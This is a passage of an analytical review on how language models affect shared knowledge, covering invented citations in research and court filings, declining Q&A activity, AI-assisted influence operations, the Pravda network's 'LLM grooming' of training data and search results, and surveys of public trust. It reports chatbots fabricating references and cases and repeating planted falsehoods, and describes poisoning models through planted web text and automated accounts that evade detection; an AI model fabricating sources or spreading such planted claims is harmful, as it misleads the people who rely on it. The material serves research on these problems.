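The newspaper study suggests the opposite. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled machine-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but some of it may be due to the newspapers rather than the models, because small papers with few editors publish more machine text and may also catch fewer mistakes of any kind.

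If error rates of 41% for machine-generated articles and 5% for human-written ones hold generally, people still wrote about twice as many faulty newspaper articles as machines did, leaving aside the mixed ones. Out of 1,000 articles, about 52 were fully machine-generated and 909 were human-written, which gives about 21 faulty machine articles and 45 faulty human ones. The 5% rests on five articles, so the real number could be quite different. At these error rates, machines would produce half of the faulty articles once they wrote about 11% of the total.

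### Invented references in published research

Checking references is a cleaner test, but it is easy to get wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter checked again and found that the software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters had broken genuine identifiers. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), used the source files instead and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations originally counted as phantoms was fabricated.

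Nine of the 13 were chimeras, which combine parts of real works, much as Galactica could have done with two of Bach's titles. One had the correct identifier for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but a made-up list of authors and an altered title. A program that only checks whether the identifier works would accept it. Comparing authors automatically caught only two of the nine, so a person had to read the entries.

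Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Some titles had always failed to match, because of misprints or because the databases didn't include the work. That failure rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess over the old rate as invented, without judging individual references.

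By August 2025, the excess of references to titles that don't exist was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. It was 1.91%, or about one in 52, on SSRN, a collection of working papers in law and the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method checks only whether titles exist, so it misses references that give a real title but false authors.

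The details point to language models as the cause of the increase in invented references after 2022, although another cause is possible. Invented references were more common in fields and individual papers whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing. They also tended to credit already prominent scientists, who had 58% more citations than the people named in comparable real references. Most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking them up.

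A separate audit in The Lancet gives much lower numbers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, as The Decoder reported. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose just as steeply, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

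Zhao and colleagues estimated that the same archive gained about 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. The difference is probably because Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them (HealthDay, 2026). A nonexistent paper has no PubMed record, so the audit probably missed many invented references. The Lancet figures are therefore better evidence of growth than of the total.

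Papers at artificial intelligence conferences also contain invented references, although their authors and reviewers ought to know the problem best. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found fabricated citations in at least 53 papers, about 1%, at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper without noticing them.

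In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. Counting all 464 as invented would have overstated the problem about fifteenfold. At the field's main American conference, the number of confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

arXiv's moderators reject papers with invented references more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references get through. They followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references were still there after peer review and editing. Reviewers are supposed to judge the argument, and few look up every reference in a list of 60.

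An invented reference proves that nobody checked it, and readers who look for the cited evidence won't find it, but it doesn't make the paper's findings false. These audits mostly document carelessness in papers that otherwise look genuine, rather than the "deep scientific fakes" whose era Michael Black predicted in 2022. However, RTTNews reported that Topaz's team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

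### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' citations are checked more strictly, because their opponents have a reason to look up every case. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, punished two lawyers whose brief relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" he wrote in *Mata v. Avianca*, as quoted by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

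Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions from courts around the world. It held an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

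The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the fabrication and a judge wrote about it. The true number of filings with invented cases must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Part of the growth may come from judges and opponents who have learned to look for them. There is also no count of all filings written with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate. Hicks writes that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. These people are the least able to check citations and may have the most to lose if one is bad.

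Retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Courts have responded with penalties and with rules requiring people to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The public record is probably safer in law than in science, since a judge who discovers an invented case won't rely on it. But judges complain that searching for fake cases distracts them from the real dispute.

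### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers in December 2022 protected the site from a flood of bad answers, but it could not stop people from asking ChatGPT their questions instead. New questions on the site fell steeply over the following years. That alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, because questions had been declining before its release and many users had long complained of unfriendly treatment.

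Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to separate these causes in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. If programmers had lost interest in such sites for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, activity should have fallen on the Russian and Chinese ones too. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to the comparison sites. The real effect may be larger, since some Russian and Chinese users still got access to ChatGPT.

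They found no significant change in the quality of posts, as measured by users' votes, so the remaining questions were not simply the hard ones. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no comparable decline in programmers' forums on Reddit, where people also go for company and opinions. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot is no worse off, but the public loses out because the answer stays in a private conversation, where nobody else can find it, correct it or vote it down.

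The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human visits to the site had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own articles, and young people's preference for social media. The foundation had also just changed how it distinguishes people from automated visitors, which makes comparisons over time less certain.

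*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) grouped Wikipedia articles by how closely they resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. After ChatGPT's launch, newly created popular articles that it could imitate well lost more views and edits than those it couldn't. Social media probably doesn't explain the difference, because it should draw readers away from both kinds. If fewer readers become editors, Wikipedia will have fewer people to find errors, including errors that come from chatbots.

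Some machine-written text is already on Wikipedia. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set two detectors to wrongly flag 1% of older articles, and they flagged just over 5% of new English ones. By the reasoning above, nearly a fifth of those flags would be mistakes, which is too many for editors to delete articles on that basis. Under a rule adopted in August 2025, English Wikipedia's administrators may delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it contains surer signs, such as references that don't exist or a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user. The rule doesn't cover machine-written articles that someone has checked carefully, but it will also miss false ones if someone has removed these signs.

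### Proofs that a computer can check

Language models fill archives with doubtful text, but in mathematics they can also supply the means of checking it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs, reported in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with proof code that a computer can check.

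Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author, human or machine, writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean's notation. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, regardless of the author's fluency or reputation. If a minus sign is missing and a later step depends on it, the kernel rejects the proof.

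Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. If somebody's definition of a prime number accidentally included 1, the kernel could approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But a proof that runs to hundreds of pages may have a statement of a few lines, and a person needs to read only those lines and the definitions behind them. A model can then write any number of proofs without overwhelming anyone. The manuscripts without such code still need a mathematician, or another program, to follow the argument.

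This works because a mathematical proof contains everything needed to judge it. But to judge the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, someone has to give the drug to patients and measure the result. A computer could check the reasoning from "these were the results" to "the drug works", but it couldn't verify the results themselves. Other public claims depend on words whose meaning people dispute, or on what a witness saw.

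Cheap partial checks exist outside mathematics. Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. They can catch citations to cases that don't exist, but they are less help when a real case doesn't support the lawyer's point, or when, as Hicks describes, an argument quietly hurts the client. Journals could run similar checks on references before publication, as Topaz's team recommends. That would remove the crudest errors at little cost and leave reviewers more time for questions that need judgement.

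Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These figures are self-reported, and a larger backlog may just mean that scientists have more good ideas. An untested hypothesis misleads nobody until it is published, but the temptation to publish grows when a model can write the paper in an afternoon and the experiment would take a year.

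## Deliberate disinformation made with language models

Marcus warned in 2022 that language models would make propaganda cheaper to produce. In Scientific American, he forecast a "tidal wave of misinformation" in which governments would attack social media and build fake websites on an unprecedented scale. He based this forecast on Russia's "firehose of falsehood", a high-volume style of propaganda described in a 2016 RAND report.

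For this forecast to come true, propagandists must produce more, people must see it, and it must change something. Roughly,

$$\text{total effect} = \text{items published} \times \text{real readers per item} \times \text{effect per reader}.$$

If a propagandist publishes ten times as many articles and each gets a tenth of the readers, total readership stays the same. Investigators have good evidence about output, patchy evidence about readership and hardly any about effects.

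### More text, but still a lot of staff

NPR reported that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since its operators started using generative AI. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a similar change at DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet. After the site adopted a language model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as before. These findings support Marcus on the first step.

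Large operations still employ many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked the model to polish internal status reports. According to one report, 300 people worked on influence operations in a single province. In another, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The low figure is more believable because officials usually have reason to exaggerate their successes in such reports.

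The same OpenAI report covers Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user connected with it drafted plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A proposal for an election interference team included local agents and large public events, neither of which a language model can provide. OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried out these plans.

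### How far the operations spread

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, an operation scores 1 if it stays within a single community or platform, 3 if it reaches several communities on several platforms, 4 if it breaks into mainstream media, and 6 if it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

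OpenAI published three further reports in 2026: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October.

| Operation (month of report) | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese comments on US technology and tariffs (June) | Little or no engagement | 1 |
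| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" (August) | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Rybar (February) | Main Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina (February) | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers, articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa (February) | One Facebook page with 3,000 followers, articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
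| Iranian fake journalists (October) | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian-run research centre in Latin America (October) | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The ratings reflect the kinds of places an operation reached, not how many people believed it. The Argentine campaign had a tiny following but was rated higher than Rybar because regional news sites published some of its articles.

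Rybar also provides a small natural experiment on what makes a post spread. A user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared, each on a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are not many, and their wording differed, but the result is what one would expect if distribution is the main constraint.

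The Iranian operation also succeeded more through where its articles appeared than through how many it produced. Its seven invented journalists pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, dates the earliest article to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. The operation averaged fewer than seven articles a month, which one busy freelancer could write without AI. It also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

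The Russian operation in Latin America got the highest rating. Its operators apparently controlled a "Social Research Center", whose local employees did research in good faith and didn't know whom they were working for. These employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced most of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one recording, during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

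CyberScoop described the two October cases as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had not given a rating of 5 before, but it had rated two operations a low 4 in February. Antoniuk quoted the company as saying that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

Copying text can be even easier than generating it. The Burke Institute claimed on its website to have world-famous experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong name. An article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts that promoted the site.

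### Effects on opinion, and on people who speak out

None of these reports measured whether anyone changed their mind. An official denial shows that officials noticed a rumour and thought it worth answering, but not how many people in La Paz believed their water was about to be cut off, or still believed it after the denial.

Propaganda that almost nobody sees can also harm public knowledge if it frightens a well-informed person into silence. Much of the Chinese activity aimed to silence critics by harassing them and filing false complaints against their accounts. The operators claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of these claims, and several of the named targets were still active, but it thought the claims should not be taken lightly.

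People most expected AI disinformation to affect elections. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts warned of floods of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) and fabricated evidence of fraud. But none of the five state-backed operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed known cases of political deepfakes from elections around the world. They found that many were not meant to deceive, and judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI.

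Such reviews are good evidence that a flood of AI disinformation did not visibly swing elections in 2024, but they can't rule out small effects. A survey of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would miss a half-point shift, which is enough to decide a close race. The Fulcrum was still warning about AI disinformation a month before the 2026 midterms, but a warning published before a vote can't show what happened in it. The audits of that campaign instead documented chatbots giving voters wrong deadlines by mistake.

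### The Pravda network

Propaganda that hardly anyone reads could still reach people if chatbots repeat it. It may end up in the text used to train a model, or a chatbot may find it while searching the web for an answer. Researchers call planting text for this purpose "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to NewsGuard's audit, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, and by the following year it covered about 150 domains and targeted 49 countries. It only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder cites an estimate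 that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

The Pravda network publishes so much text for so few readers that researchers suspected its intended audience was software. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) proposed this explanation, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls it almost certain. The network may instead publish millions of articles to impress its funders, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Whatever the motive, DFRLab found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models, along with other signs that models had absorbed it.

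In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by Harvard's Misinformation Review, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

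They attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If a rumour is about an obscure laboratory in Armenia, the only pages that mention the laboratory may be the ones spreading the rumour, so a search returns those. All 34 citations came in answers to ten narrowly worded questions. The other three questions were about famous false claims that news organisations had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda.

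The two audits differ partly in method. The Harvard study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies to critics in general that the company tests claims in the month they spread, before chatbots can find a rebuttal, so later tests will give different results. This is a good defence of the monthly audits but a weaker one of the Pravda audit, which used stories from as far back as April 2022.

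The Harvard study has its own weaknesses and describes itself as preliminary. Repeating a question 32 times doesn't produce 32 independent tests, so the comparison rests on ten narrow questions and three broad ones, all asked in English on one day. More importantly, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had no such link. Counting links can show what a chatbot found in a search but not what it learned in training, so the study tests the search route much better than the training route.

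Propagandists can also exploit data voids by planting stories on subjects that reliable sources neglect, or by inventing a story so new that nobody has debunked it. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a false claim that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, according to The Decoder. Lawfare describes how such stories spread through fringe outlets until chatbots pick them up and reinforce them.

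A government that controls the press can also fill gaps in the available information with its own content. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, a gap that Lin and Blachez attribute to differences in the available sources.

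The remedy depends on whether propaganda reaches a chatbot's answers through training or through web search. Developers can leave propaganda out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with the Pravda network for a multilingual European model. For web search, somebody has to publish reliable pages on neglected subjects, or the chatbot has to warn users when it finds only poor ones. To test the effect of training directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with Pravda pages and one without, and question both with web search switched off. Any difference in how often they repeated the network's claims would be due to training.

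Neither audit estimates how often ordinary users come across this material. To see it, a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and get an answer that did not challenge the claim. The companies that run chatbots could count how often this happens, and the Harvard study recommends that they publish such data in aggregate.

### Operations that nobody reports

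All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody detected, so it could overstate or understate how well such campaigns work. A campaign that provokes a government denial is easy to notice, so failures may be undercounted. But even an effective campaign may never appear in a report if its accounts pass for ordinary citizens.

Developers also see only what happens on their own systems. When the Chinese user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. It had gone ahead without ChatGPT but had little success. No video on a related YouTube channel had more than four views. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, models with open weights that an operator can run privately, where no developer can monitor or ban their use.

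OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results too. Catching propagandists makes it look responsible, and their failures make its product look less dangerous. The June report is the most awkward example. One of the Chinese groups had argued that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other was linked to accounts claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI calls entirely false. OpenAI needs data centres, so it was judging campaigns that went against its own interests. The posts about data centres were deceptive mainly about who was posting them, and OpenAI acknowledged that they linked to genuine news stories and that the debate was legitimate.

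For these reasons, the rise from a maximum rating of 2 in May 2024 to a 5 in October 2026 is weak evidence of a trend. Propagandists may have become more effective, or OpenAI may have become better at finding elaborate operations and more inclined to write about them.

### Would automated accounts change this?

On one reading of this record, easily generated text has changed little because propagandists never lacked text. They still need followers, editors who accept their articles and local people who lend them credibility. The demand-side objection predicted this, and most of the operations above fit it well.

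The other reading is that these operations used language models only to write posts. People still ran the accounts, chose the targets and pasted in the text. Software could take over that work too, running thousands of accounts that each keep a consistent personality, talk to real people for months and adjust to their replies. Such accounts could earn followers instead of buying them, and could make an opinion look popular. In a neighbourhood group with 50 active members, ten invented neighbours who agree with one another would be hard to ignore, and posts there face much less competition for attention than on a national platform.

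Automated accounts that befriend people online are worrying because chatbots have moved people's views by several points in experiments, and such an account could have many of these conversations. But the accounts would have to get past platforms' defences and hold the interest of people who never agreed to take part in a study. They would also compete with one another, and people may start ignoring friendly strangers if their feeds fill up with them.

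So far the evidence comes mostly from simulations. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which automated accounts learn when to post and how to avoid detection, or coordinate over many rounds of simulated discussion. These studies show how such accounts can affect software and simulated users. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows the possible scale. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examines political propaganda among 93,713 agents that had written 673,127 posts by early March 2026. Because the audience consists of agents, however, the findings can't show what people would believe.

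There are early signs that propagandists want to automate more of their work. The group that posted about data centres asked ChatGPT for code to help manage accounts on several platforms, and in internal reports it discussed building believable, long-lasting identities. OpenAI found no evidence that the group's posts spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. This is weak evidence against the second reading, but the group had automated only part of the work.

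The deciding evidence would be a largely automated group of accounts that starts without followers, a bought audience or friendly news outlets, and then gains steady attention from real people. Platforms have the data to look for one. They could compare how many real users each operation reached per staff member before and after it automated its accounts. If that number stays flat as the accounts multiply, attention limits the operation's reach, but if it rises with the number of accounts, automation has removed that limit. Researchers would still have to survey people in the affected communities, and in similar ones that the accounts never entered, to find out whether anybody's beliefs had changed.

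## Surveys and field studies of public trust

Propaganda that changes nobody's opinion could still do harm if hearing about it convinces people that they can't believe anything. In 2022, Marcus feared that people would no longer know what to trust. Surveys find low trust in news, but it was already low before ChatGPT existed. In a large field experiment, readers who learned how hard it is to recognise AI fakes trusted their newspaper slightly less but read it more.

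### When less trust is a loss

For shared knowledge, the ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones matters more than the overall level of trust. A person can distrust chatbots yet use one every day, or trust the news in general yet be unable to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons about generative AI, therefore examines whether the lessons help people distinguish genuine news from false news.

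Imagine that 80 of every 100 people trust a careful newspaper and 40 trust a website that invents stories. Two different warnings about fake news could then have these effects:

| People out of 100 who trust | The newspaper | The website | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| After a warning that helps people tell them apart | 78 | 10 | 44 |
| After a warning that makes people doubt everything | 64 | 24 | 44 |

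Suppose 100 people read an accurate newspaper and a website that publishes made-up stories. One warning about false news leads 30 of them to stop believing the website and two to stop believing the newspaper. Another leads 16 to stop believing each. Average trust falls by 16 points in both cases, but the first warning does a lot of good because it mostly reduces belief in false stories. A survey question about trust in "the news" can't distinguish the two cases. Falling trust in chatbots is equally ambiguous, since it helps people who would have accepted a wrong voting deadline but hurts those who ignore a correct one.

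### Use and trust in 2026

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys online news users in dozens of countries for its annual Digital News Report. In the 2026 edition, 10% of respondents said they used AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Press Gazette. Among those under 35, 16% did. Weekly use reached 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain.

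About a fifth of people surveyed trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news generally. In Britain only 6% trusted chatbots' answers. The Reuters Institute suggested that low trust may partly explain low use. That is plausible, but people who rarely use chatbots also have fewer chances to find out whether they are any good.

Use for all purposes is much higher. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC at the University of Chicago asked American adults how often they used AI for personal activities. Between April and November 2025, the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Many of these users ask for recipes or help with an email, which requires little trust. But people who say they distrust AI may still rely on its answers to important questions, since participants in the experiments on reliance readily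 adopted wrong answers.

Two surveys before the 2026 midterm elections show how much the wording of a question can matter. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%), find out how to register (10%) or decide whom to vote for (10%).

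Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October and found a much lower figure, with only 8% saying they were using AI chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The AP-NORC poll has a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Timing is also an unlikely explanation, because interest normally grows as an election approaches.

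However, the surveys asked different questions. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, some of whom may never have done so. It also asked about "AI", which could include the summaries above search results, whereas Pew asked about chatbots. Pew's 8% is therefore the better estimate of how many people were consulting chatbots about the elections in mid-October, while AP-NORC's 21% is closer to the share who were open to using AI for this. Eight percent of American adults is more than 20 million people, but about half of adults use chatbots for something, so only about one chatbot user in six was asking about the elections.

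Surveys are even less reliable when they ask people whether they have been deceived. In a Scripps News poll, 43% of voters said that political advertisements made with AI had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Voters who hadn't realized they were fooled would have answered no, and others may have answered yes because they mistook a genuine advertisement for a fake. The poll is good evidence that many voters felt deceived, but the number who actually were could be higher or lower.

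### Whether trust was already falling

The Reuters Institute's average for trust in news had already slipped between 2021 and 2022, then stayed close to 40% from 2023 to 2025, as chatbots spread. It fell to 37% in 2026, a small change after three flat years. These figures don't fit well with the claim that language models destroyed trust in news, because trust should then have fallen faster after November 2022.

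*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) asked Americans in experiments on political scandals whether they trusted the media. Among participants who saw a scandal but no reply from the politician, 28% and 33% trusted the media in two experiments in early 2021, and 23% did in both experiments in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. These were online samples, so the exact percentages may not hold for all Americans, but they show that distrust was widespread before ChatGPT's release. Public concern was already evident in 2019, when 89% of Americans in a survey cited by the paper said they came across made-up news at least sometimes.

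The timing is similar for science. In Pew's surveys, Americans' confidence in scientists fell most during the first two years of the pandemic, and had recovered slightly by 2024. The drop came before Galactica, the kind of model that Snoswell and Burgess feared would erode public trust in science.

None of this proves that language models had no effect. Without them, trust might have recovered after the pandemic, but nobody can observe that. A sharp fall after 2022 wouldn't have proved that language models caused it either, because wars, elections and politicians' attacks on the press also affect trust. Separating the effect of AI from these other causes requires experiments.

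### The liar's dividend

A politician caught making an offensive remark can say that the report is fake. The more fakes people have heard of, the more believable that excuse becomes. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of escaping blame by calling true evidence fake.

Schiff and colleagues tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched the video and others read text based on its transcript. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The claim either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, or blamed the politician's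 opponents and called on supporters to rally.

Both claims worked against written reports, raising an index of support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the report without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. Even people who identified with the other party became more supportive, although they still disliked the politician on average.

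Video was much harder to deny. Claims that the footage was a deepfake didn't raise support in the first experiment. In a repeat just after the 2022 elections, claims that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while claims that appealed to uncertainty again had no such effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change, including heightened partisanship after the elections and greater awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) described the evidence on video as inconclusive and ran a new experiment comparing false deepfake claims with apologies.

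The wording may partly explain the difference between text and video. The politician only had to deny that a written story was true, but had to claim that somebody had faked the video, which is a more specific accusation. The result for video also may not last, because participants answered before convincing AI-generated video was widely available, and an excuse that sounded far-fetched in 2021 may sound reasonable now.

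These experiments give only limited support to the idea that AI makes lying more rewarding. In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention fake news. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology, but by only 0.06 compared with the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians could deny things long before AI, so much of the liar's dividend may predate it.

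A politician's single false claim about a scandal did not damage trust in the media compared with no response at all. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, probably because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right. It is less clear whether the claims made people doubt the scandal itself. Earlier experiments used a vaguely worded question and found no significant effect. In the last experiment, participants had to say whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. Real voters may hear such claims every week for years, and experiments with a single claim can't measure the effect of that repetition.

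### A newspaper quiz about AI pictures

A warning can cause doubt even when nobody lies. In 2022 experiments that Schiff and colleagues cite, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them suspect genuine political videos too. Someone who becomes suspicious in an experiment might still read the same newspaper the next morning, so researchers also need to observe what people do.

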